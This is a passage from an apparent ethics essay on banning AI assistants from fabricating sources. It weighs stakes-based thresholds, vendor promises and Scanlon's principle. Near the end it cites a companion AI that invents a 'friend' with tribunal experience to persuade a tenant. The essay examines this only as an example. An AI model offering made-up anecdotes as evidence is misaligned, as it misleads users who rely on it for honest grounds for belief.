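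The ban fits less well with a standard based purely on stakes. Suppose a companion without internet access is 95% sure that it remembers the title of a film critic's essay correctly, and a mistake would do as much harm as a right answer would do good. The threshold for answering is then 50%, so the companion should name the essay, perhaps with a hedge, but the ban forbids it. When an assistant can easily look up a source, the ban does little harm and also protects third parties whose interests the maker can't foresee, but users lose some useful answers when no lookup is possible.

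A vendor's promises can add to the ban on fabrication but can't weaken it. A legal vendor that advertises up-to-date law owes its customers a check for later decisions, and a companion that advertises nothing still may not invent a case. This rule is stricter than one based only on promises. For example, a barrister might knowingly accept a list of half-remembered case names, some of which may not exist, as leads to look up. Scanlon's principle would let the barrister release the vendor from its duty, but a strict ban would not, unless it exempted names that the tool clearly marks as unconfirmed.

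The ban most helps users who can't check sources, so it fits the argument that casual products need care. But that argument may conflict with how a maker would set the other thresholds for different products, if the maker assumes that legal tools always need the higher one.

The companion's anecdote also shows a gap in the ban. A rule limited to published sources would allow "a friend of mine", because it isn't a court case, a paper or a quotation. Yet the tenant treats the friend's experience as evidence, much as the lawyer treats a judgment. The ban could cover anything an assistant offers as a reason to believe a factual claim. A maker can tell that the anecdote is false without a database, because it already knows that the companion has never been to a tribunal and has no friends who have.
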